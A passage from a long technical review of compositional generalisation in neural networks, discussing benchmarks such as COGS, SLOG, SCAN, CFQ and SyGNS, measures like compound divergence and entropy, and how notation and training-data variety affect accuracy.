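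They therefore added questions that this shortcut doesn't answer. In "Noah ate the cake beside plates that was cooked", the singular "was" shows that "cooked" describes the cake and not the plates. BART got 14% of such questions right and T5 got 22%. However, the training set contained only three of the four combinations of singular and plural, and the test used the fourth. The answer depends on whether the verb matches the nearer noun, and three combinations aren't enough to establish that rule. Phillips's recurrent networks failed on a similar problem, where the answer depended on a match between a question and a name's position. The low scores on these questions are therefore weaker evidence about grammatical structure than the part-of-speech results.

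### More structural cases

COGS has only three cases of structural generalisation, which is a narrow basis for a claim about a whole class of models. *SLOG* (Li and colleagues, 2023) extended COGS with 17 structural categories, including modified indirect objects, relative clauses such as "the cat that Emma gave a cake to", and questions such as "What did Emma give to the cat?". Models that were nearly perfect on COGS did far worse on SLOG.

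Wei (2026) reproduces the scores by category in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*. A Transformer trained from scratch averaged 27.1%, and T5 averaged 40.6%. Modified subjects were again among the hardest categories, with the Transformer scoring 0% and T5 0.8%. Modified indirect objects are also absent from training, but the Transformer scored 42.5% on them and T5 scored 53.8%. LLaMA, a larger pretrained language model, scored 28.9% on modified subjects and 71.2% on modified indirect objects.

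So a new role alone does not make these models fail completely. An indirect object comes after the verb, as the modified nouns in training do. The word order and variable numbers in "Emma gave the boy on the chair a cake" are closer to those in the training sentences than they are when the modified noun comes first.

Additional training can also help with nesting. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) describes two versions of T5 that were first trained to transform the syntax of sentences. They did 8 and 14 percentage points better than ordinary T5 on relative clauses nested five or more deep.

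### What the notation contributes

Wu and colleagues argue in *ReCOGS* that much of the failure on COGS comes from arbitrary details of its logical forms. For example, the network writes each variable as three symbols: "x", an underscore and a number. After a comma, "x" occurs 44,846 times in the training set, while "Emma", the most common name, occurs 4,279 times. The network must overcome this imbalance to write a name after a comma. When Wu and colleagues deleted the "x" and the underscore, which carry no information, a Transformer's accuracy on a name that moves from subject to object rose from 74.4% to 91.9%.

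The numbers cause a different problem in the nesting cases. They are word positions, so longer sentences need higher numbers. If the highest number in the training set is 47, a test sentence may require 48, a symbol the network has never had to produce. No training example shows when to write it, much as none showed Phillips's networks when to give the withheld name.

Wu and colleagues dealt with this by joining existing training examples and renumbering their variables, which adds high numbers without deeper nesting. With up to 3,072 joined examples, both LSTMs and Transformers improved enough on nested sentences to pass the best published results for Transformer-based models.

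But the joined examples are also longer, so they give the networks practice in writing long outputs as well as high numbers. Kim and Linzen's error analysis suggests that length was the larger problem. Their networks ended the output too early in 90.3% of the errors on nested sentences, and got everything right except the numbers in only 0.5%. Either way, Wu and colleagues' experiment shows that the original scores of zero are weak evidence about whether the networks can handle nesting itself.

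### From 0% to 82.7% on modified subjects

Modified subjects need no new numbers, but they need familiar ones in unfamiliar places. In training, modifiers always go with fairly high numbers, and their terms never come first after the starred ones. Wu and colleagues accept that a learner could reasonably conclude from this that subjects can't have such modifiers, but they wanted to know how much of the failure was due to the numbering and order. They made three kinds of change to the training set:

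- They moved some modified objects to the front of the sentence, as in "The box in the tent Emma was lent". The box is still the theme of the lending, but it now has the number 1, and the term for "in" comes first.
- They also added the filler word "um" at random places in some sentences, which shifts the numbers without changing the meaning.
- In a separate experiment, they added participial phrases to subjects and objects, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze". One version gave these phrases a label of their own, `acl`, and another gave them `nmod`, the label for prepositional phrases.

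The table gives average accuracy on modified subjects, in per cent, over 20 runs.

| Training set | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Some objects moved to the front | 18.6 | 8.1 |
| Objects moved and "um" added | 20.5 | 8.7 |
| Participial phrases with the label `acl` | 24.7 | 54.9 |
| Participial phrases with the label `nmod` | 82.7 | 88.7 |

The 20.5% accuracy is the clearest evidence for Wu and colleagues' explanation, because the changes that produced it affect only numbers and order. But the explanation is incomplete, since the Transformer still fails on almost four sentences in five.

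The 24.7% is harder to interpret. Moisio and colleagues point out that participial phrases bring a new kind of meaning into the training set, and their 2026 rerun casts doubt on numbering as the cause of this gain. The LSTM's 54.9% is still notable, because an ordinary network with no built-in grammar got more than half of a structural case right.

The 82.7% no longer measures structural generalisation, because the shared label gives "a leaf painting the spaceship" the same kind of logical form as "a leaf on the spaceship". To the network, "painting" is in effect another preposition, so it has already seen subjects with this structure in training. The test only requires it to put "on" where it has seen "painting", which is a known word in a new role, like "hedgehog" as an object.

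Wu and colleagues attribute the failure on modified subjects mostly to how COGS names its variables. Yao and Koller's part-of-speech version is strong evidence against this, because its targets contain no variables and BART and T5 both still scored zero. Word order is a more plausible cause than variable numbering, since T5's mistake in that version was to write a verb where training sentences always had one.

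Numbering variables by word position also helps networks in some ways. In the final version of *ReCOGS*, the numbers are random, so a network can't use them to tell which word a variable belongs to. On modified subjects in this version, Transformers averaged 4.5% and LSTMs 13.4%. Overall performance rose when Wu and colleagues restored the word positions and kept their other changes.

Removing variables altogether creates a different problem, because some meanings can't be expressed without them. In one variable-free notation, "A zebra needs to walk" becomes `need(agent=zebra, xcomp=walk(agent=zebra))`. Wu and colleagues observe that this formula means that a zebra needs a zebra to walk, possibly a different one. The 2024 study of syntactic transformations used a variable-free notation for its SLOG results, so its gains don't show that T5 became better at tracking which variable is which.

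### Parsers with a built-in grammar

The structured parsers avoid most of these problems by dividing the work. In the AM parser, a neural network assigns each word a type, which specifies what the word can combine with. Hand-written rules then combine the words into a meaning. The rules work at any depth of nesting, so the network only has to choose the right types.

On SLOG, the AM parser averaged 70.8%, far above T5, but scored zero on two of the 17 categories. One of them contains relative clauses such as "the cat that Emma gave a cake to", which, according to Wei, the parser's rules can't express. A built-in grammar therefore also limits what the system can learn.

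Wei (2026), in *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization*, replaced the rules with a simplified version of combinatory categorial grammar, in which types also specify direction. The type S\NP belongs to a word or phrase that needs a noun phrase (NP) on its left to make a sentence (S). The type NP\NP belongs to one that needs a noun phrase on its left to make another noun phrase. "The cake on the table burned" then works as follows:

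1. "On" combines with "the table" to give "on the table", of type NP\NP.
2. "The cake" is an NP, so it combines with "on the table" to give a larger NP.
3. "Burned" is of type S\NP, so it combines with this NP to give a sentence.

The result of the second step has the same type as "the cake" alone, so it can go wherever a noun phrase can, and a learner doesn't have to learn anything separately about modified subjects.

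Like the AM parser, Wei's system uses BERT, a pretrained network, to represent the words. Another version uses a larger network instead. An earlier system of Wei's, from the paper on SLOG without hand-written rules, learned how to combine types instead of using fixed rules. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| SLOG category | T5 | AM parser | Learned rules | Fixed rules | Fixed rules, larger network |
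|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase on indirect object | 53.8 | 90.4 | 100 | 97.6 | 99.3 |
| Prepositional phrase on subject | 0.8 | 57.6 | 0 | 92.8 | 94.5 |
| Relative clause on subject | 0.2 | 55.8 | 4.7 | 61.9 | 52.0 |
| Nested clauses, depth 5–12 | 5.3 | 100 | 100 | 17.7 | 64.8 |
| All 17 categories | 40.6 | 70.8 | 67.3 | 75.9 | 90.7 |

The fixed rules can handle nested clauses of any depth, but the system with BERT got only 17.7% of the deepest ones right, and its accuracy varied widely between runs. The errors come from the network that assigns the types, so a built-in grammar can guarantee the right meaning only if the network assigns the right types.

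Wei attributes the gains over the AM parser to direction. On the five categories that move a modifier or a gap to a new position, the fixed rules with BERT scored an average of 29.9 points higher than the AM parser. Most of that difference comes from the relative clauses on which the AM parser scores zero, and without them the average is about 13 points. The two systems also differ in their types and training, and Wei acknowledges that no experiment can remove direction from this grammar and leave the rest intact.

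The system with learned rules is a useful comparison because its types also specify direction. Each word position repeatedly updates its state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. All positions use the same learned update, and there is no separate component that combines phrases. The system still relies on hand-written grammar, since its training targets come from parses made with fixed rules.

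This system was perfect on modified indirect objects and got every modified subject wrong in all ten runs. Its training data had modifiers only to the right of the verb, and it did not generalise to modifiers on the left. The fixed rules with BERT got 92.8% on the same sentences. Types that specify direction are therefore not enough, and the hand-written rule for joining a noun phrase to its modifier seems to explain the difference.

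The learned system's intermediate scores also average complete successes and complete failures. It scored 41.4% on questions that contain modified nouns, but Wei found that it got every sentence right in six grammatical patterns and every sentence wrong in four. All four failures involve questions about an object in the active voice, such as "What did a mouse award to a girl?". Wei says this is because SLOG's training set contains no questions, so the system never saw a verb without its object. But Moisio and colleagues describe training questions such as "What did Emma eat?", and SLOG's training set has 8,600 more examples than COGS's, which Wei assumes is the same set. A lack of questions therefore can't explain the failures, although the training set does seem to lack questions with verbs like "award", which take two objects.

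A designer can also use a grammar to produce training data. Yao and Koller report that a sequence-to-sequence model scored 100% on every COGS case after its developers extracted a grammar from the data and trained the model on extra examples generated from it. The extra examples included deeper nesting, and the model handled nesting only up to the depth of those examples.

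## Which training data make generalisation possible

Extra training examples can turn a failure on COGS into a perfect score, but if they contain the structures in the test, the network no longer has to generalise. A more informative question is which training data help a network handle combinations that are absent from those data. Researchers have studied this by measuring some property of a split and checking whether it predicts accuracy. One measure compares the training set with the test set, and two others describe how varied the training set is.

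### Compound divergence

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, measure how many new combinations a split requires. They call the rules that generate the sentences atoms, and the combinations of rules within a sentence compounds. In their view, a good test has the same atoms as the training set, about equally often, but different compounds. They illustrate this with four questions:

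- Training: "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?"
- Test: "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?"

The training and test sets each contain every question pattern, verb and name once. But the training set pairs "who" with directing, while the test set pairs it with producing.

To put a number on the difference, let *p<sub>k</sub>* be the share of compound *k* among the compounds in the training set, and *q<sub>k</sub>* its share in the test set. The Chernoff coefficient

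$$C_\alpha=\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\,q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Compound divergence is 1 − *C*, with *α* = 0.1. Atom divergence uses the same formula on the atoms, with *α* = 0.5. The lower value for compounds makes it matter mostly whether a compound occurs in training at all, and much less how often.

In the example, suppose we count only the pairings of a question pattern with a verb. Neither test pairing occurs in training, so compound divergence is 1, while atom divergence is 0. If a tenth of a larger training set used the test pairings, each with a share of 0.05 in training and 0.5 in the test, the coefficient would be 2 × 0.05<sup>0.1</sup> × 0.5<sup>0.9</sup>, or about 0.79, and compound divergence would drop to 0.21. With *α* = 0.5, compound divergence would still be 0.68.

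Real compounds can be larger than pairs, and Keysers and colleagues give less weight to a compound that nearly always occurs inside a larger one. Their program builds a split by adding one example at a time to the training or test set, choosing examples that bring both divergences close to their target values. For the hardest splits, it makes compound divergence as large as possible while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02.

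They applied the method to SCAN and to CFQ, their own test with database queries. CFQ has 239,357 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, and uses 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The Universal Transformer is a Transformer that reuses the same weights in every layer.

| Network | CFQ, random split | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random split | SCAN, maximum divergence |
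|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

The hardest splits have a compound divergence of about 0.70 on CFQ and 0.74 on SCAN. On splits with intermediate divergence, accuracy fell as divergence rose. For CFQ, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, whereas the difference in length between training and test examples accounted for only 11% to 22%. According to *-CFQ* (2020), the same relationship holds for architectures designed for compositional generalisation.

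These splits also require more than the "jump" split. A network may see "jump left twice" and "jump around left thrice" in training and then have to translate "jump around left twice" in the test. Treating "jump" like the other verbs doesn't help in this case. *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks* (2021) reports that most models that scored nearly perfectly on the "jump" split scored below 10% on SCAN's maximum-divergence splits.

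Still, splits with almost the same divergence can differ a lot in difficulty. The three hardest CFQ splits all have a compound divergence between 0.69 and 0.72. The networks scored between 29% and 37% on the first, but given the averages in the table, they must have scored below 14% on average on the other two. The measure is also little help in improving a training set, except by adding the test compounds themselves.

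### Entropy

Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, look at how varied the training set is in one position. They use a version of SCAN with eight verbs, in which every command joins two shorter ones with "and" or "after". One verb, say "jump", can appear in training only where its action comes last in the output, as in "run twice and jump left" or "jump left after run twice". The test set consists of 7,056 commands where that action comes first, such as "jump left and run twice".

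Other verbs can also appear in the place where "jump" appears in training. If *p(v)* is the share of verb *v* there, the entropy in bits is

$$H=-\sum_{v}p(v)\log_2 p(v).$$

- If all eight verbs are equally common, *H* = log₂ 8 = 3.
- If "jump" is the only verb, *H* = 0.
- If "jump" takes half of the commands and the other seven verbs share the rest, *H* = 0.5 × log₂ 2 + 0.5 × log₂ 14, or about 2.4.

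At three bits, every verb except "jump" appears on both sides, so the training set contains plenty of evidence that the verbs are interchangeable, but at zero bits no verb appears on both sides.

Wold and colleagues raised the entropy in two ways. In the first, they started with "jump" alone and moved more and more of the commands to the other seven verbs, in equal shares. In the second, they added one verb at a time and kept all the verbs in use equally common.

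In both experiments, accuracy rose with entropy for a recurrent network, a convolutional network and a Transformer. The Transformer did best at every entropy level with the first method, but the three did not clearly differ with the second. All three did poorly at one bit of entropy, whereas Gordon and colleagues' equivariant network, which is built to treat verbs as interchangeable, solved the task even at zero bits.

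The second method also increases the number of possible training commands, from 6,174 with one verb to 49,392 with eight, which could by itself improve accuracy. The first method avoids this problem because every training set has 6,000 different commands. In a further check with the first method, the Transformer did about equally well with 3,000, 4,000 and 6,000 commands at the same entropy.

Generalisation also depends on how a given amount of entropy is distributed across verbs, and the best distribution differs between architectures. At two bits, the first method gives "jump" about 63% of the commands and each of the other verbs about 5%, while the second uses only "jump" and three other verbs in that position, all equally often. The Transformer got close to 100% with the first method but only about 80% with the second, so it benefited more from a few examples of every verb than from many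 examples of three. The other two networks showed the opposite pattern, gaining more between one and two bits with the second method.

### More verbs for the "jump" split

In SCAN's original "jump" split, only three other verbs show how a verb behaves in longer commands. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, added new verbs that follow the same rules, such as "swim" and "clap". They removed other examples to keep the training set from growing, and "jump" still appeared only by itself. The more verbs they added, the better LSTMs and Transformers did on the unchanged test set, with Transformers becoming nearly perfect. With enough verbs, 2,000 training examples were sufficient for a high score, compared with about 13,200 in the original set.

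Each new verb has to appear in several longer commands. In one training set, 10% of the verbs appeared in 500 longer commands each, 30% in ten each, and the rest in only one each. Networks trained on this set struggled even when there were many verbs. This agrees with the entropy results, since most of the examples came from a few verbs.

Patel and colleagues also trained a Transformer on a language with 50 verbs and then continued training it on the original SCAN set. When they let all the weights change in the second stage, the network did very badly on "jump". When they let only the word representations and the output layer change, it was nearly perfect. The rest of the network had therefore already learned to treat verbs in a way that could extend to "jump", and further training with only three example verbs undid this when all the weights could change.

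In *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023) separated the effect of the number of words from that of the number of examples. They trained a Transformer for the same number of steps in every condition. The table gives its percentage accuracy on the "around right" split.

| Training set | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 19.9 |
| Twice as many basic words, larger set | 73.0 |
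| 20 times as many basic words, same size as the row above | 96.1 |
| 20 times as many basic words, full size | 99.4 |

Most of the gain after the first step comes from adding words rather than examples. The researchers argue that a varied training set is harder to memorise, so learning the rules becomes the easier way to fit it. To support this, they made training sets 200 times larger by copying the whole vocabulary, so that "walk left twice" also appears as "walk2 left2 twice2". This raised accuracy on "around right" to 95.5%. If each copy uses only its own words, every copy lacks its version of "around right", so the gain is hard to attribute to better evidence about that phrase.

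The effect was much smaller on GeoQuery, a set of 877 geography questions written by people. On a split that tests new query patterns, 20 times as many basic words raised accuracy from 42.4% to 47.9%, and 200 times as many raised it only to 45.7%. Repetition had a larger effect there. Accuracy on the original set fell to 24.8% when Zhou and colleagues began training with only a fifth of the examples and added the others gradually, and to 1.7% when they began with a fifth of the basic words.

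Adding verbs differs from data augmentation, another common use of extra data. The augmentation method GECA finds fragments that occur in the same contexts and swaps them. On SCAN, it produces longer commands with "jump", which the test withholds from training. Patel and colleagues argue that a high score after such augmentation no longer demonstrates compositional generalisation.

Familiarity with the output can be enough to make the test easy. Changing the translation of "jump" from JUMP to WALK throughout the data meant that the network saw the right action, WALK, in many longer outputs, although in training it still saw the word "jump" only on its own. A Transformer then scored nearly 100%. This result supports Lake and Baroni's explanation of why "turn left" was so much easier than "jump".

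A designer can also present the existing data differently. In *Can Constructions “SCAN” Compositionality?* (Katrapati and Shrivastava, 2025), a program finds recurring templates in the training commands and replaces some of the words with numbered slots. An ordinary Transformer translates the result, and the program puts the words back. Accuracy was 47.8% on "jump" and about 20% on "around right". One source of error is that "turn around right" and "walk around right" seem to share a template but translate differently. The scores are modest even though the program, not the network, does much of the generalising to new fillers.

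### From words to phrase structures

Moisio and colleagues suggest that what worked for verbs should also work for phrase structures. Their measure, type diversity, is the number of different constructions in the training set that belong to the same grammatical category as the tested item. They count the rules that build a category, not the word combinations they produce. "A cat" and "the mouse" count as one kind of noun phrase, because the same rule builds both.

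The original COGS training set has three kinds of noun phrase: simple phrases ("a cat"), names ("Alice") and phrases that contain a prepositional phrase ("a cat on a mat"). At the lexical level, each word counts as a construction. COGS has about 400 nouns, and even the class of verbs that take a clause, such as "say", has 20 members. A network therefore has far more evidence that "hedgehog" belongs with other nouns than that "a cat on a mat" belongs with other noun phrases. Moisio and colleagues argue that this imbalance explains why structural cases seemed harder than lexical ones.

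They first reran Wu and colleagues' experiment with participial phrases ("A leaf painting the spaceship froze"). Wu and colleagues thought the gain on modified subjects came from variable numbers and word order. If so, adding the phrases to subjects alone should work as well as adding them to both subjects and objects, because only subjects give practice with the low numbers and early terms that the test requires. In the rerun, a Transformer scored 32.0% with the phrases in both roles and 0.2% with them in subjects alone.

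The difference makes sense if the network has to learn a category. When participial phrases appear only in subjects and prepositional phrases only in objects, nothing in the training data indicates that nouns with either kind of phrase are interchangeable. When participial phrases also appear in objects, both kinds occur in the same role. Brakel and Frank proposed that animal nouns had connected male and female nouns in their simulation in much the same way. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.6 points, but the mean of 32.0% is still far above 0.2%.

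Moisio and colleagues then added more kinds of noun phrase to COGS, using a slightly different notation for the logical forms. Each row of the table includes the additions from the rows above it. The scores are percentages averaged over 12 runs.

| Addition to the training set | Accuracy on modified subjects |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7 |
| Participial phrases in subjects | 6.2 |
| Participial phrases in objects | 16.8 |
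| Adjectives | 26.0 |
| Relative clauses | 55.4 |
| Plural nouns | 69.3 |
| New verb tenses | 73.3 |
| Two artificial kinds of phrase | 92.4 |

The additions made the training set up to 60% larger, so the first row already includes 60% more examples of the original kinds. Without those extra examples, accuracy was 2.1%, which rules out size as the explanation. The tenses are a second control, adding variety to verbs but not to noun phrases. Their four-point gain is well within the variation between runs.

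The last row is less convincing than the others. In "the dog a2 a deck", the nonsense word "a2" stands between two noun phrases like a preposition, and its logical form differs from that of "on" only in its label. The network still has to give prepositional phrases a new role, but it has seen subjects with a very similar structure. Without the artificial phrases, the network still reaches 73.3%, far above the zero that earlier researchers reported.

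### Equal variety for words and structures

COGS can't give phrase structures as many relatives as nouns have, because English doesn't have 400 kinds of noun phrase. Moisio and colleagues therefore turned to SCAN, where they could invent as many constructions as they liked. They withheld one item in each of three categories, apart from one simple example:

- The verb "jump".
- The phrase pattern "opposite", as in "walk opposite right". Invented relatives include "avaa", where "walk avaa left" means LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN.
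- A pattern that takes three phrases and carries out the second, then the third, then the first. Its relatives use other orders.

They added as many as 90 verbs, 90 phrase patterns and 16 three-phrase patterns to the training data. Combining five, six and four levels of variety in these categories gave 120 training sets of roughly equal size. They trained 14 networks on each set. For all three categories, accuracy was between 0% and 3% with little variety and rose to between 60% and 90% with more. The two structural categories were no harder than verbs.

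More variety in one category sometimes changed accuracy on another. Adding 90 phrase patterns raised accuracy on "jump" from 3% to 14% when there were ten extra verbs, but lowered it from 93% to 76% when there were 90. Because the size of the training set was nearly fixed, the added patterns left fewer examples of each verb, so adding variety can lower accuracy when data are limited.

This is the best evidence that words and structures can be equally easy, but the invented structures are simpler than those of English. A single word, such as "avaa", signals each invented structure, whereas a prepositional phrase in COGS can begin with any of three prepositions and contains another noun phrase. Learning "avaa" could therefore be partly like learning a new word with an unusually complicated translation.

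SLOG is a harder test of the idea. Moisio and colleagues used 13 of its 17 categories, leaving out one where accuracy was already nearly perfect and three with variable names that never appear in training. After they changed the notation and added adjectives, participial phrases, plurals and tenses, average accuracy rose from 27.7% to 47.7%. Accuracy rose from nearly zero to about 80% on one category of nested modifiers and to about 35% on prepositional phrases modifying subjects, but it reached only 1.8% on relative clauses modifying subjects.

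SLOG also withholds relative clauses from subjects, so fewer constructions appear in both roles than in the enlarged COGS. That may explain part of the lower score on prepositional phrases. But the same additions should have helped with relative clauses too, and the number of such constructions doesn't explain why they hardly did.

Some of the improvement also came from the notation. For questions such as "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?", the correct formula has the question mark as the recipient, which never happens in training. The question mark appeared more than once in 63.2% of the outputs when the terms followed the order of the sentence, but in 18.1% when the formula introduced the jacket before the roles. Moisio and colleagues still attribute most of the overall gain to the greater variety of noun phrases.

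### Why divergence predicts failure in one study and success in another

In the 120 SCAN variants, accuracy rose with compound divergence, the opposite of what Keysers and colleagues found. Both results can be correct, because the two studies raise divergence in different ways. Keysers and colleagues rearrange examples between the training and test sets, so higher divergence means the test requires more unfamiliar combinations. Moisio and colleagues keep the test set fixed and add new constructions to the training set, which raises divergence by creating compounds that the test never uses.

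This effect can be large. Suppose every compound shared by the training and test sets contains one of the three verbs in the training set. If we add 90 equally common verbs and keep the training set the same size, each shared compound falls to 3/93 of its former share of that set. This multiplies the Chernoff coefficient by (3/93)<sup>0.1</sup>, or about 0.71. A compound divergence of 0.40 would rise to about 0.57, even though the test is unchanged and the network has more evidence about verbs.

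Keysers and colleagues intended compound divergence for splits with an atom divergence of at most 0.02, and a training set with 90 verbs that the test never uses is unlikely to meet that condition. However, they also report that splits with a higher atom divergence generally had lower accuracy, whereas in the SCAN variants atom divergence and accuracy rose together. Compound divergence is therefore a reasonable guide to difficulty among splits of the same data, but not for comparing training sets with different vocabularies or constructions. It is still unknown whether more variety would raise accuracy on the maximum-divergence splits; Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

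### Data and architecture

The experiments with verbs and noun phrases refute the strongest claim about architecture, that ordinary networks can't generalise in these ways. The same kinds of network that had scored near zero succeeded when the training data changed, even though the new data still left out the tested combination. In the best-controlled cases, the amount of training data also stayed the same.

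Architecture still affects how much variety a network needs. The equivariant network needed none in the restricted position, while the ordinary networks needed well over one bit. On the original COGS data, Yao and Koller's structured parsers got most modified subjects right, while BART and T5 got none right. A built-in grammar can thus replace much of the evidence that an ordinary network has to get from its training set.

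Which training data make generalisation possible depends on which part of the grammar the designer builds in. In a single run on COGS, Wei's system with learned rules for combining phrases got every lexical case right but failed on every modified subject, as it had on SLOG.

Critics of ordinary networks can reply that people need less variety. In a collection of speech to children, Kim and Linzen found prepositional phrases on the subjects of statements only 13 times, compared with over 100 times on objects. Children therefore hear some modified subjects, so COGS requires a larger generalisation than they have to make in this case. But Kim and Linzen think speakers can probably also understand modifiers in positions where they have never heard them, such as on the subject of a clause inside another embedded clause.

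In *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language*, Kim and Smolensky (2024) taught adult English speakers an artificial language, showing them modifiers in only one position. The learners tended to produce modifiers in new positions as well, even when their knowledge of English made the resulting structures less plausible.

This experiment shows that people can generalise as COGS requires without seeing several related constructions in the new language. But the adults already knew from English that many kinds of noun phrase can fill the same roles, whereas the networks in most of these experiments started from random weights. We therefore can't tell whether people need less variety than networks or had already encountered it in English.

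## When a test is fair and what it measures

The experimenter marks a network wrong when it fails on a combination that its training set lacks, but the training set may not settle which answer is right. The 24 training sentences of the dog split, for example, don't rule out a language in which "dog" is never an object. This is underdetermination, where the evidence is compatible with more than one theory. English has words with this restriction, such as "he", which can be a subject but never an object. A learner that used "he" wherever it could use "boy" would make mistakes.

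The missing sentences can even count as evidence against the answer the tester wants. Suppose a learner assumes that the 24 training sentences are a random sample of the language's sentences. If the language has all 32 sentences, there are 10,518,300 ways to choose 24 of them, and only one leaves out every sentence with "dog" as the object. If the language forbids those sentences, the 24 are the whole language and the only possible sample. The training set is therefore about ten million times more likely if the language forbids those sentences. Elman's network behaved consistently with this argument when it stopped predicting "boy" as an object.

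The tester knows that the sentences were not drawn at random, but the learner doesn't. The tester also can't justify an answer by saying that their own grammar allows "boy chases dog", because the learner has to work out that grammar. To call one answer correct, the tester needs support from the training data or from what people do with similar data.

### A learner that only looks things up

In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) judge whether a test is fair by its training data. They treat a task as a tree of functions, each of which passes its output up to the next, and use a very simple learner to define a fair training set. The learner is given the shape of the tree and, during training, the correct value at every point in it, not just the final answer. For each function, it stores the inputs and outputs it has seen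 in a table, and it gives no output for an input it has not seen. A training set is fair if this learner then gets the whole task right, which it will if every function has received each of its possible inputs at least once during training.

Here is a small example with quantifiers (words such as "every" and "some"). The task is to decide whether a conclusion follows from a premise, as in "Every dog slept, so every poodle slept". Both sentences have the same quantifier, "every" or "some". The nouns are "poodle" and "dog" or "robin" and "bird", in either order, which gives eight problems. Solving one takes two steps:

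1. Compare the nouns. The premise's noun is either narrower than the conclusion's ("poodle", then "dog") or broader ("dog", then "poodle").
2. Look up what the quantifier does with that relation.

| Quantifier | Premise's noun is narrower | Premise's noun is broader |
|---|---|---|
| every | Doesn't follow | Follows |
| some | Follows | Doesn't follow |

Suppose the four training problems are the two with "every" and the dog nouns, and the two with "some" and the bird nouns. This set is fair. To judge "Every bird slept, so every robin slept", the learner needs to know that "bird" is broader than "robin", which it has stored from a problem with "some". It also needs to know what "every" does with a broader noun, which it has stored from a problem about dogs.

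Suppose the training set has six problems and lacks only the two in which "every" goes with a broader noun. It has more examples than before, but it is unfair because one cell of the table is empty. In the remaining problems with "every", the conclusion never follows. That fits the meanings of both "every" and "most", since "most poodles slept" doesn't imply "most dogs slept", and "most dogs slept" doesn't imply "most poodles slept". A learner can't tell from these examples whether the word means "every" or "most".

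The definition removes the ambiguity partly by giving the learner the categories, through the values inside the tree. In the example, these values encode that "poodle" relates to "dog" as "robin" relates to "bird", so the learner doesn't have to discover the similarity. In the dog split, labelling "dog" and "cat" with the same category would likewise rule out the grammar in which "dog" behaves like "he".

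### How networks did on a fair task

Geiger and colleagues built a much larger task of this kind. A typical sentence is "every tall kid happily kicks every rock", and sentences can also contain "no", "not every" and "does not". With 100 words in each class of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, there are over 10<sup>26</sup> pairs of sentences. The network has to classify the first sentence as entailing the second, contradicting it or doing neither ("neutral"). Six networks trained on 500,000 examples, which included the correct relations between the parts of each pair. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the hardest version, in which the training set contains only what fairness requires.

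| Network | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors | 88.0 | 54.0 |
| Tree network, one sentence at a time | 67.0 | 53.7 |
| LSTM, one sentence at a time | 98.4 | 52.5 |
| LSTM with attention between the sentences | 73.7 | 47.3 |
| Tree network, both sentences together | 99.7 | 80.2 |
| The same, with a more powerful way to combine parts | 99.9 | 90.3 |

The three answers are equally common in the test, so guessing would score 33%. In this language, a pair in which one sentence entails the other always has an even number of negative expressions, and a contradictory pair has an odd number. A program that counted these expressions and never answered "neutral" would score 67%, more than the first four networks, with a much simpler strategy than logical reasoning.

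Geiger and colleagues attribute the failures to architecture. Three of the four weak networks compress each sentence into its own vector before comparing the two, although the inference depends on matching the sentences part by part. The fourth, an LSTM with attention, can match words but can't combine the matches into larger phrases. Doubling the size of the vectors made almost no difference.

This conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison favours the two successful networks because, like the lookup learner, they receive the correct tree for the pair of sentences. An LSTM has to discover that structure. The training set is fair to a learner that already has the tree, but the definition doesn't guarantee that the same examples are enough for a learner without it.

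### Quantifiers, modifiers and negation

*SyGNS* (Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui, 2021) tests whether networks can combine quantifiers with modifiers when they translate English into logical forms. The training set contains every quantifier in sentences without modifiers ("Two tigers ran"), but only one quantifier in sentences with modifiers ("One small tiger ran"). The test set combines the other quantifiers with modifiers ("Every small tiger ran"). The table gives a Transformer's exact-match accuracy in per cent when the targets are first-order logic formulas.

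| Quantifiers seen with modifiers | Test: "one", "a" | Test: "two", "three" | Test: "all", "every" |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 99.9 | 18.1 | 8.3 |
| two | 34.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| every | 2.1 | 0.1 | 100.0 |
| one, two and every | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

The network extends what it learned about "one" to "a", but hardly at all to "every". Part of this failure is another case of underdetermination. The formula for "One wild cat ran" means that something is a cat, is wild and ran. A learner could conclude that "wild" narrows down the cats, or that it adds a second claim about the cat, alongside the running. Both rules produce the same formula with "one", so the examples with "one" can't show which is right. The rules produce different formulas with "every", because "every wild cat ran" doesn't mean the same as "every cat was wild and ran". Yanaka and colleagues give an error like the second reading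 as typical of the Transformer.

The failure on numerals can't be explained this way, since both rules give the correct formula for "two wild cats ran". Using an automatic theorem prover, Yanaka and colleagues found that the network's formula followed from the correct one in 91.3% of cases, but the correct one followed from the network's in only 21.1%. The network had usually left out the modifier, which makes the formula true but incomplete.

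Even this failure depends on the notation. When the target was a list of short clauses instead of a formula, the same kind of network, trained on modifiers with "one", got 96.9% of the numerals right. In a notation without variables or brackets, "all small cats" and "two small cats" differ only in the first symbol. With that notation, accuracy on universal quantifiers after training with "two" rose from 0.0% to 90.9%. Yanaka and colleagues conclude that simpler notations make generalisation easier. This is generally true, but with the variable-free notation and the same training, accuracy on "one" and "a" fell from 34.0% to 10.5%.

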